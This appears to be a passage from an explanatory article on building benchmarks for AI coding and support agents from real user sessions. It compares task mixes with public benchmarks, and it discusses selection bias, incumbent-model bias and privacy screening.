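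Across seven models, success and corrections had a correlation of −0.92. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The success rates also need careful interpretation, since the changes from the original sessions reached the pass mark only about 78% of the time. This was partly because the criteria included things code alone can't satisfy, such as explaining the change to the user.

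### How far public tasks are from real requests

In October 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming software, published *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026), a study of 4,782 sessions with its coding agent. The researchers used a language model to sort about 14,000 user messages into 16 types, and concentrated on the one-third of sessions with at least three messages. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks but only about 45% of the messages in these sessions. The rest included requests to explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command. Users also switched task types within a session, for example from a feature request to a question about existing code and then to a review. The labels are approximate, since three models agreed on only 76.1% of them.

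Half of all the sessions had just one message, so Harvest's single prompts aren't unusual in themselves. SessionFarmer probably found later messages so important because it kept only changes of at least 100 lines, which tend to take longer to discuss.

Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages each, without adding or removing requirements, to test whether giving instructions gradually makes a task harder. Four models attempted each version three times. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change success rates. The differences varied by model and were mostly no larger than those between repeated runs. A company could therefore estimate its agent's success rate reasonably well from one-message tests but still budget only half of what it will spend. The messages were written in advance, so no user reacted to a mistake or changed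 a requirement in response to the agent's work.

Lv and colleagues measured the distance between benchmarks and 76,155 OpenClaw sessions. They compared the shares of each kind of task using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of shares and *M* is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no kind of task in common. If half of users' requests were bug fixes and half were questions, the result for a benchmark containing only bug fixes would be 0.31.

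| Benchmark | Distance from OpenClaw sessions |
|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 |
| Claw-Eval | 0.335 |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 |
| WebArena | 1.000 |

RealClawBench is closest because its tasks came from these sessions, but it was also closest to a later batch of sessions that supplied none of its tasks. WebArena's 1.000 means its tasks fall outside the categories for OpenClaw use. A company that wants an agent to operate websites would get a very different table.

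Slinko and colleagues found similar variety among users. Three public collections of coding sessions differed from JetBrains' sessions and from one another, and two of them had far more requests to run commands. A benchmark that matches one company's users may therefore match another's poorly.

### Customer support

Somebody has to decide what the right outcome of a support conversation was, because there is no merged code change to undo and usually no test to run. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes test sets made from real conversations with identifying details removed. Three operations analysts labelled each example and explained their decisions, and the team took the majority label as the correct answer. The team used the labels to develop judge models and then A/B tested 11 versions of its agent. The paper reports large gains, but gains alone don't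 show that the offline scores predicted which versions would do best.

*CirrusBench* (2026) draws on a cloud provider's service records. It has 1,925 tasks, 425 of which require tools, and measures both whether the answer is correct and how efficiently the agent resolves the problem.

Other support benchmarks use invented conversations. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tests 17 models on 500 fixed scenarios and uses a judge model to screen the generated conversations for realism. *Beyond IVR* (2026) checks its synthetic conversations against the standards that client companies use for real calls. The synthetic conversations scored 84.37%, comparable to production calls, but a similar average score doesn't mean the invented callers have the same problems as real ones.

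The retailer could adapt Meta's method to its old refund emails. It would take a customer's message, restore the order to its state before staff responded, and check whether the assistant issues the same refund as staff did. This would work well for the leaking kettle. But correct refusals leave no refund in the database, so the retailer would have to find them separately. And if staff made an exception or a mistake, an assistant that followed the policy would fail the test.

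### Which requests survive

Only a small part of the recorded work becomes a task:

| Set | Starting material | Tasks | Examples of what the filters remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Tens of thousands of changes | 132 | Conversations with several prompts, documentation, changes to appearance |
| RealClawBench | 76,155 sessions | 281 | Work that needs subjective judgement |
| SWE-Together | 11,260 sessions | 109 | Changes that a person mostly wrote |
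| CropChat | 5,851 sessions | 242 | Changes under 100 or over 5,000 lines |

Some of this reduction is deliberate sampling. Lv and colleagues had 5,260 sessions they could score but drafted only 414 tasks. The missing requests also differ from the ones that remain, which is a more serious problem. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that Harvest probably favours clear, well-specified requests. It also omits every request that never led to a merged change, including those the developer abandoned after the assistant failed.

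Building a benchmark from accepted work can favour the model already in use. Suppose a company's current model handles 600 of 1,000 coding requests acceptably. A new model also handles 600, but only 450 of them are the same. A benchmark built from the current model's 600 successes would give it 100% and the new model 75%, although they are equally good. In practice the gap would be smaller, because developers edit the code before accepting it and a model doesn't always repeat its successes. The company could reduce the bias by adding failed requests and having its engineers write the solutions.

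Comparing the overall mix of tasks with the original sessions might not reveal the problem. Lv and colleagues found that their final tasks closely matched the original sessions in task type, number of user messages, available tools and tool calls, with a divergence below 0.05 on each, but none of these features shows how clear or difficult a request is.

### Privacy and outside checks

Production sessions can contain passwords, private code and customers' names. RealClawBench's sessions came from employees of one organisation. Its developers replaced private details, had people review every task, and rejected tasks they couldn't make safe without changing the meaning. They note that tasks involving private services or files are more likely to be removed. Privacy screening therefore changes the mix of tasks. A retailer that screened its own cases would probably lose some involving fraud, since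 the evidence often consists of names, addresses and payment details.

Meta can't publish Harvest because the tasks contain Meta's source code. It has released the instructions for its filters, so other companies can copy the method, but outsiders can't look for faulty tests the way OpenAI's engineers did in SWE-bench. Cursor doesn't state how many tasks CursorBench has, and it has changed the tasks repeatedly, most recently adding longer assignments and then extending the time limit. Anyone can inspect CropChat's tasks, but developers may train future models on them. That is less likely with ByteDance's private set, though only ByteDance can check its tests.
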